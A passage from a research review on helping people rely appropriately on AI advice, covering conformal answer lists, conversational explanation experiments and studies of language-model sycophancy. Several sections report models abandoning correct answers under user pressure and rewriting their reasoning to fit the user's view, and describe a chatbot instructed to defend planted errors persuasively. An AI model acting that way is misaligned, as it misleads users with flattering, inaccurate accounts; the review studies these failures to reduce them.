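No trial seems to have shown people a conformal list only when they asked for it. Cresswell and colleagues kept the list on the screen for every question. Hullman and colleagues mention letting experts query a prediction set, but only as an idea for future research.

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for the ones on which users press a button to see the list. In the earlier example of 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, if users ask for the list on half of the hard questions and a tenth of the easy ones, they see 18 lists, and only about 76% of those contain the right answer. A developer could calibrate on questions for which earlier users had asked for the list, but would have to recalibrate whenever users' habits changed.

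A button would also hide the most useful part of the list from many users. In the trial, people gained most from seeing that the model had only one plausible answer, and users who never ask for alternatives would not learn whether there are any. The system could avoid this by stating the number of other candidates beside its first answer and showing the candidates themselves on request. A user who read "1899 (one other possible answer)" would have a reason to ask for the other answer.

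## Explanations through conversation: a loan-approval experiment

In a conversation, people can ask for what they are missing and take in one reply before asking for the next, whereas buttons and lists offer every user the same kind of help. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether conversation helps people rely on an AI adviser appropriately ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who asked for explanations in conversation and people who looked up the same explanations on a dashboard both gave up right answers for wrong advice far more often than people who got no explanations. People who talked to a language model did so most often. The researchers had expected the conversation group to do better than the dashboard group.

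### Ten loan applications

The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. Each application listed 11 features, such as income, loan size and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI system's prediction and decided again. The system was a conventional prediction model, and the researchers picked the applications so that it was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, 20 people working without the system were right about 60% of the time.

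Five groups of 61 or 62 people differed in what came with the verdict:

- verdict only: no explanation
- dashboard: explanations under tabs
- guided conversation: a chat window where people chose questions from menus
- personalised conversation: the same chat, which also commented on the three features each person had named as most important to their first decision
- language-model conversation: a chatbot based on GPT-4, to which people could type any question

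The dashboard and the conversations drew on the same five methods of explanation. Users could find out:

- which features had mattered most to the verdict, from a bar chart of what had counted for and against it
- the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the verdict
- what the verdict would be for a profile they had edited themselves
- how one feature affected creditworthiness in general
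- which sequence of steps led to the verdict

They had to look at two kinds of explanation before deciding, so they chose which explanations to see but could not skip them altogether.

Suppose the system advises against a loan. In the guided conversation, the user picks the question about the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, and the assistant replies that the applicant would count as creditworthy with a good credit history. It then offers to show how a feature affects verdicts in general, and the user chooses credit history and gets a chart. Someone who wondered "why not creditworthy?" now has an answer, much as Weld and Bansal had hoped. But the answer only explains how the model works. None of the five methods supplies evidence from outside the model that would help the user judge whether this applicant would repay the loan, so when the verdict is wrong, even a perfectly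 accurate explanation only shows how the model reached it.

### More agreement, but not more selective

| Group | Correct decisions | Agreed with the AI | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Guided conversation | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
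| Personalised conversation | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Language-model conversation | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI system significantly more than the group that saw only the verdict, and all four were significantly worse at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly, and no group reached the 70% that people would have scored by always agreeing.

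The table also lets us estimate whether people became more selective. The rate of agreement is p·a + (1 − p)·b, where p is the system's accuracy and a and b are the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. Solving this together with the formula for correct decisions gives approximate values for a and b. People who saw only the verdict accepted about 76% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With the guided conversation, they accepted about 90% and 87%. Underreliance therefore fell from about 24% to 10%, but overreliance rose from about 70% to 87%. In every 100 decisions, people gained about ten correct ones by accepting more right advice and lost about five by accepting more wrong advice.

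With the language model, people accepted about 87% of the right advice and 93% of the wrong advice, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model had been highly confident in two of its three errors, and those applications may have misled people as well, which could explain why they accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. The comparison with the verdict-only group is more informative, because both groups judged the same ten applications.

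The guided conversation had the highest RAIR and was the only interface that improved it significantly over the verdict alone. The evidence for this improvement is weaker than for the fall in RSR, because the test across all five groups gave a p-value of 0.026, above the researchers' threshold of 0.0125. The guided conversation and the dashboard did not differ significantly on any measure of reliance, so the experiment does not show that a conversation by itself makes people rely on an AI system more than a dashboard does.

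Only the language-model group had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group. But He and colleagues added that group in a follow-up outside their registered plan, so random assignment did not balance it against the other four groups. Each person's RSR is also calculated from at most three decisions, because the system was wrong only three times.

### Understanding and trust

According to the paper's abstract, the conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's tests found no significant difference in either. Aishwarya (2023) reports the averages in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a thesis on the first four groups. On a five-point scale, people rated how much the explanations had helped them understand the important features at 4.24 with the guided conversation and 4.09 with the dashboard. Ratings of whether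 they could understand why the system gave particular explanations averaged 3.95 with the conversation and 4.13 with the dashboard. Trust in the system averaged 3.41 with the conversation and 3.40 with the dashboard, compared with 2.87 for people who saw only the verdict.

The researchers also measured understanding objectively. After each decision, people named the three features that had influenced them most, and the researchers scored how closely these matched the features that mattered most to the model. The average score was 0.79 out of 1 for people who saw only the verdict and 0.88 for the dashboard and both menu-based conversations. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the dashboard and menu-based groups.

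But this score measures whether people adopted the model's reasons as their own, which someone can do by copying the bar chart, without being able to tell when the model is wrong. People with higher scores made more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.33), but they also agreed with the AI system more (0.47) and were less likely to resist its wrong advice (−0.30).

### Did people only feel that they understood?

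He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. Someone may feel they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. By this account, users who explore several explanations come to think that they understand the system and that it has good reasons for its verdicts. A fluent chatbot would strengthen the illusion by making the explanations sound more plausible.

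Some of the results are consistent with an illusion of understanding. People who felt more strongly that the explanations had helped them understand the important features tended to resist wrong advice less (a correlation of −0.29). This feeling had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). But people filled in the questionnaires at the end, so following the advice may have made them think they understood it. Generally trusting people also reported better understanding and resisted wrong advice less, which could produce the correlation without any illusion.

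The account fits the language-model group less well. If an illusion caused this group's extra overreliance, its members should have felt that they understood more, or trusted the system more, than the other groups with explanations. But they did not rate the explanations significantly higher, and their trust was, if anything, slightly lower. Participants did not have to explain how the system worked or predict its next verdict, so the experiment did not measure whether they understood it as well as they thought.

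Random assignment supports the conclusion that adding the dashboard or a menu-based conversation increased overreliance, although the researchers excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for those groups and the verdict-only group. The reason is still conjecture, and there are simpler possible reasons than an illusion. Every explanation started from the system's verdict, so people who saw several may have felt that they had seen several arguments for it. Some people in the language-model group also asked the chatbot for its opinion of the applicant, and may have taken its reply as independent confirmation. Tiredness could also have contributed, since people in the language-model group were paid £4 for an expected half hour of work but took an average of 62 minutes.

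*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar loss of selectivity with explanations that involved no conversation. People who saw only a model's predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

Explanations can have the opposite effect when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only its answers, and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5%. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas a loan application doesn't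 show whether the applicant will repay.

### What people learn by asking

The case for dialogue is stronger when the aim is to understand a model. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, had people learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other chose questions from a list, such as what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, and read the answers one at a time in a chat window. Both groups then predicted the model's output without help.

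People who had asked questions did significantly better. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from this group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. Yet they did not feel that they understood the model better. An illusion of understanding would have raised that feeling without improving their scores.

Participants who understood the model best asked more questions, especially about individual attributes. They typically asked first which attributes mattered most, then looked at what happened when those changed. This supports letting people take in an explanation one part at a time, but participants chose the order themselves, and people who grasp the model quickly may simply ask better questions.

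The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions with a meaningless attribute added as an attention check. This may have removed people who misunderstood the model as well as people who weren't trying.

Understanding can also help people choose between models. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), participants had to pick the best of three neural networks. The networks made identical predictions on the examples shown but for different reasons, so participants had to choose based on the explanations. They chose better after talking to human experts who posed as the system. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with a trained chatbot and again found an improvement over reading without a conversation, with 20 people in each group.

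These experiments tested whether people could predict a model's decisions or choose between models, not whether they could catch a wrong answer. Someone might predict every decision a loan model makes and still believe all of them, including the wrong ones. In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) plan to test reliance directly by having people judge, with advice from an AI, whether someone is lying. They expect dialogue to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

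Interaction also takes time. In an online experiment about an algorithm for university admissions, 199 people used different kinds of explanation, and the interactive ones improved understanding the most but took longer. Mindlin and colleagues note that this experiment did not measure what people could already guess about the algorithm, which makes the benefit of interaction less certain. In the loan experiment, people with the guided conversation took 18 minutes longer on average than people with the dashboard but were not significantly more accurate.

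### When the chatbot defends its mistakes

The loan chatbot explained another model's verdicts. In everyday use, a chatbot usually answers questions about its own claims. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did when a chatbot's answers contained planted errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

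- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert
- summarising a scientific article of 700 words, with 11 planted errors
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors

The researchers measured overreliance in the summary and trip tasks as the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. In the survival task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar stretches, and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance.

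People who relied too much on the chatbot while planning the trip tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the result. In the survival task, people who overrelied heavily went back to the chatbot for each item, while those who overrelied little read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. People who overrelied little also tended to read the task carefully at the start and make small, precise edits to the summary.

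These are correlations, and a person in a hurry may both paste more and check less, so preventing the pasting might not prevent the errors. The study also gave each short stretch of a recording the person's overreliance score for the whole task, so the recordings do not show whether the person missed an error at that moment.

Follow-up questions did not reliably protect people from overreliance. In the survival task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as doubt about the chatbot's answer, but it appeared only in groups of recordings with high overreliance. These people's questions were sensible. One question, "But there is no air on the moon?", was a good objection to the chatbot's claim that matches are crucial there. Another participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and concluded,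 "it convinced me".

However, the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons, so asking it to justify the ranking was bound to produce more arguments for the mistake. A chatbot without such instructions might have corrected itself, or given in to the user whether or not the user was right. We also cannot conclude from nine people that follow-up questions made anyone more likely to accept an error, because people who found the task hard may have both asked more questions and ranked worse. Follow-up prompts also seldom changed the conclusions of Kim and colleagues' participants, who questioned an ordinary ChatGPT.

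The kind of question people asked may matter more than whether they asked one. One participant with low overreliance asked the chatbot what conditions were like on the moon and how each item could be used there, then worked out the ranking alone. Those questions produced facts to reason from, whereas asking the chatbot to defend its ranking produced arguments for that ranking. This is a single example, and the facts came from the same unreliable chatbot, though participants could have checked them with the search engine open beside the task.

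## When the user suggests an answer

A user who doubts an answer often has another in mind and asks, "Could it be X?" The suggestion may contain knowledge that the system lacks or has failed to use. Suppose someone asks when Milan was founded, and the system answers 1899, the year the football club AC Milan was founded. The user remembers from school that the city is older than the Roman Empire and asks, "Could it be around 600 BC?" This makes clear that they mean the city and gives the system a date to check, which can reveal the mistake.

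Suppose another user asks when AC Milan was founded. The system correctly answers 1899, but the user is thinking of the rival club Inter and asks, "Could it be 1908?" If the system agrees, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It may even find a source that seems to support the wrong date, because Inter's full name is Internazionale Milano, and a search for "Milan", "founded" and "1908" will bring up articles about Inter.

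Both users phrase the suggestion the same way, so the system has to check the suggested answer to know whether to accept it. Language models sometimes agree without checking. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to adopt a user's stated view, whether it is right or wrong. They trace it partly to training that rewards the answers people rate highly, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

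### Evidence for and against the user's idea

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed decision support that starts from the user's own ideas. It illustrates this with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against that idea and any alternatives you bring up, and rarely offers an opinion. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster.

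Most AI advisers work like Bluster. A user can often ask "why not B?", but the reply gives only reasons against B, even though B may be right. Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI, and it works like this:

1. The system may narrow a long list of options to the plausible ones, without recommending any.
2. The user picks an option to examine.
3. The system shows evidence for and against that option, however likely or unlikely it seems.
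4. The user keeps the option, rules it out or turns to another, and repeats this until they decide.

In Miller's example, a doctor has to identify a mark on a patient's skin. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The mark's colour, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it.

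The argument for this approach is based on how people make decisions. Someone who notices a puzzling symptom thinks of possible causes, judges how plausible each one is, and settles on one until new evidence turns up. Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then examine those one by one. Good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A recommendation from an AI system disrupts this process, because a doctor then has to work out whether to trust the system as well as what is wrong with the patient.

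Miller intends the approach for important, fairly rare decisions, and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. A question-answering system would frustrate most users if it never gave an answer, such as a date they had asked for. But the system could answer first and still show evidence for and against any other answer the user suggests.

### What happened when people tried it

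In the first controlled test, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. A model was right about half of the houses. It scored how strongly each feature, such as the house's age, supported a price band:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands)].

If 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of the others are, newness has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A negative weight counts against the band.

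| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence on the prediction, but not the prediction | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence on all three bands, but no prediction | 53% | 24% |

With evidence on all three bands, overreliance was 21 points lower than with a prediction, and underreliance was seven points higher. The formula for correct decisions gives 61% with the evidence and 54% with a prediction. If the rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, the prediction would lead to more correct decisions once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

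The evidence could also mislead people. For one expensive house, every feature supported "medium" and several counted strongly against "high". All the participants chose "medium".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested something closer to a system that shows evidence on request. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group of 91 could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, and 57 of them (63%) opened it every time. The score was the average squared error of the estimates, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The group with buttons scored 0.23, people with no help scored 0.20, and people who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.17. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the buttons helped.

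Participants in both experiments saw which features the model counted for and against an option, but no passages from outside the model. They could check the model's reasoning only against their own ideas about houses or incomes, which is far less decisive than reading a passage that gives AC Milan's founding date.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they accept something. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme, which might be false, was present. The AI system was right 70% of the time. They measured people's threshold for saying yes as

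c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where the hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a c of 0.64. Someone who accepts 70% and 23% can tell the two apart about equally well, but has a c of only 0.11 because they say yes more readily.

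Accuracy was similar in all the groups. Compared with people who had no help, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.21 lower for those who could also explore other interpretations. It was 0.09 lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, but that difference could be chance, as could the gap between 0.09 and 0.19. This group was also the slowest, at 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. A system that answers first and then takes suggestions works in much the same way as a recommendation combined with exploration, and in that group, exploring alternatives did not noticeably restore the threshold people had without help.

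### Follow-ups and side-by-side comparisons

In these experiments the system did not have to judge the user's idea. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how well language models judge such ideas. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several versions of Llama, multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model they picked questions that another model had answered differently. The model being tested was right on about half of these questions, and the other model was right on the rest.

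They then presented the other answer in several ways. In one version, the model got both answers together in a new conversation and had to choose the more accurate one. In the rest, the user gave the other answer as a follow-up. The table shows averages over the eight models.

| How the model got the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
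| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up with the answer alone, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the other answer more often when it came as a follow-up with full reasoning than when the answers were presented side by side. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it 86% of the time as a follow-up and 57% side by side, and GPT-4.1 accepted it 36% and 27% of the time. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 38% as a follow-up and 46% side by side. A flat statement without reasons, "The answer should be C", was the most persuasive.

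The side-by-side comparison made models more reluctant to accept right suggestions as well as wrong ones. To see whether this is worthwhile, let p be the share of challenged answers that were right at first, f the rate at which the model gives up right answers, and g the rate at which it gives up wrong ones for the right suggestion. Then

share right afterwards = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

When p, the share of challenged answers that were right, is 50%, as in the experiment, the model is right 62% of the time after the side-by-side comparison and 61% after the follow-up with full reasoning. If p were 90%, the figures would be 68% and 56%, both far below the 90% the model would score by ignoring every suggestion. Even with the side-by-side comparison, reconsidering improves accuracy only if p is below about 64%. So the value of suggestions depends heavily on whether users make them mainly when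 the system is wrong.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for current systems and ordinary questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers chose questions that models disagreed on, which tend to be hard.

### Facts that models hold and puzzles they concede

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight newer models with extended reasoning switched off, and two of them again with reasoning at its maximum. They graded 103,939 replies. Each conversation began with a neutral question. A scripted user then pushed the same answer three times, in words such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." When the question had a known answer, the user's answer was wrong.

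By the end, the eight models without extended reasoning had conceded only 1.3% of well-anchored facts, such as common knowledge about science and civics. They were much less reliable on logic puzzles. In a puzzle about neighbours and their pets, for example, the user might insist that the Dane owns the dog. A single clue that gives the dog to the Swede would refute this, but without one the model may have to combine many clues. For each wrong answer, Yang and colleagues used a program to find the smallest number of clues that refuted it. Models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16. Each hard question was paired with an easy one about the same puzzle, so the difference doesn't come from the puzzles.

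Most of these concessions came on puzzles the model couldn't reliably solve without pressure. Among the harder puzzles, models gave in on 35.5% of those, compared with 3.5% of the ones they could reliably solve. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with science questions. When a user suggested a wrong option, GPT-4.1 gave up 2.9% of its right answers to school-level questions and 58.5% of its right answers to much harder ones. For o3, a model built for reasoning, the figures were 0.3% and 3.1%.

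A user who wrongly suggests 1908 to a current model is therefore unlikely to change its answer if the model firmly knows when AC Milan was founded. An obscure date is riskier, because the model may not know enough to check the suggestion. A search could supply the date, but Yang and colleagues tested the models without such tools. They also never had the user suggest a right answer to a factual question or a puzzle, so a model that refused every correction would have scored perfectly. The 1.3% is therefore evidence only that models resist wrong suggestions about familiar facts.

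### What a flip rate hides

Researchers often summarise sycophancy as a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when a user objects. This rate does not distinguish correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes SycoBench-600, a test that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from acceptance of genuine corrections.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that models can behave very differently when they change an answer after a user objects. They ran about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 models and compared each exchange containing an objection with an identical one without it. In one task, models had to follow two counters through a small program and say whether one ended above a given value. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped its wrong answers more often than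 its right ones, by 51 percentage points. Under most of the civil objections, it wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and those calculations mostly led to the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. When it showed no new calculations, it switched 98% of the time.

The wording of the objection also matters. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite view with users who only questioned the answer. How often a model gave in to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how often it gave in to the other (the average correlation between the rankings was −0.01). GPT-5 mini, for example, changed its verdict 38 points more often than usual when the user stated the opposite view, but only five points more often when the user just questioned the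 answer. So a developer who tests a system with "are you sure?" learns little about how it will respond to "could it be X?"

Suggesting an answer as a tentative question may be safer than stating it. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), earlier research by Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy rises as the user moves from a question to a statement to a conviction. A model should therefore be less likely to agree with "Could it be 1908?" than with "I'm sure it's 1908".

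### Why agreement is weak confirmation

When a system agrees with a suggestion, the user may feel that two separate judgments support it. But the system might not have reached that answer without the suggestion. How much its agreement is worth depends on how often it also agrees with wrong suggestions. With p, f and g as before,

share of accepted suggestions that are right = (1 − p)g / [(1 − p)g + pf].

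About half of the suggestions in Kim and Khashabi's experiment were right. Of those that models accepted after being told "The answer should be C", about 55% were right, so the models' agreement was almost no evidence that a suggestion was right. When models were shown both answers side by side, the figure was about 64%. If the models' first answers had been right in 90% of cases, the figures would be only 12% and 17%.

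An answer that the model gives before anyone suggests it is much better evidence. Suppose that, when asked neutrally, a model gives the right date 60% of the time and any particular wrong date 5% of the time. If it gives a date that the user already thought 50% likely, the user can now be about 92% sure of it. The model's answer is still not fully independent of the user's, because both may have picked up the same popular mistake.

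Sometimes a model's agreement reflects only the tone of the conversation. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on a set of topics 93% of the time when the prompt framed the exchange as a casual chat with a friend, but only 5% of the time when the prompt was neutral.

A system can also mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes people trying to work out the rule behind number sequences. If an AI system shows only examples that fit a person's guess, even a perfectly rational person will grow more confident in a wrong guess. The examples are all valid, but none of them can expose the mistake. A user who suggests 1908 and gets only passages that mention 1908 is in the same position.

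RAIR and RSR would not measure the harm done when a system confirms a user's mistake, and the quiz players' results suggest that this harm can be large.

### Handling a suggestion

Telling the model not to be sycophantic is an obvious remedy, but *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction had little effect on most models and made some of them more sycophantic. The experiments point to a procedure with four steps:

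1. Add the suggested answer to the list of candidates, without marking it as the user's.
2. Compare it with the original answer in a fresh context, where the model sees the question and both answers but not the conversation.
3. Show the user passages for and against each answer.
4. If the answer changes, state what new information changed it.

In the AC Milan example, the system would compare 1899 with 1908, find the articles on the club and on Inter, and keep 1899 as its answer. It could reply that 1908 is Inter's founding year and show both passages. In the city example, it would reply that it had taken "Milan" to mean the football club and that an article on the city gives a date around 600 BC.

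Nobody seems to have tested the first step by itself, but it follows from how models behave when told whose answer is whose. Yang and colleagues recommend asking a model to compare candidate answers without naming a favourite. Labelling text as the model's own can also mislead it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument against an answer they had got right. On average, the models gave up the right answer seven percentage points more often when the prompt said the model itself had written the argument.

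Researchers have tested the second step on models but not with users. Kim and Khashabi found that the side-by-side comparison gave the best balance of good and bad changes, and they advise users to start a new session for it. Their results suggest that the benefit is modest when half the challenged answers are wrong and larger when most are right. Judging by the logic puzzles, letting the model reason at length may help more when the answer takes several steps to check.

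A fresh context does not protect a model from a persuasive argument. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the user applied no pressure, but the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers after reading an argument for a wrong option. The models had written these arguments on instruction, as they would if a system asked them to make the best case for the user's suggestion. The third step should therefore rely on passages from outside the model, chosen for relevance to the question rather than support for either answer. Experiments with people partly support this step. Evidence on every option helped in the house-price task but not in the income task, and in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read retrieved passages were misled less often than people who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT. None of these experiments let users suggest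 an answer to a factual question.

The fourth step guards against changes based only on the user's objection. Kim and Khashabi noticed that when models gave in, they seldom apologised and instead discarded their earlier reasoning or bent it to fit the user's answer, so the new reply could read as if the model had found a real mistake. Requiring a system to name the passage or calculation that changed its answer gives the user something to check. If it cannot name one, it should keep its original answer. The recalculations by Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that changes based on new work are more often right, but no experiment has yet tested whether users make better decisions when a system tells them why its answer changed.
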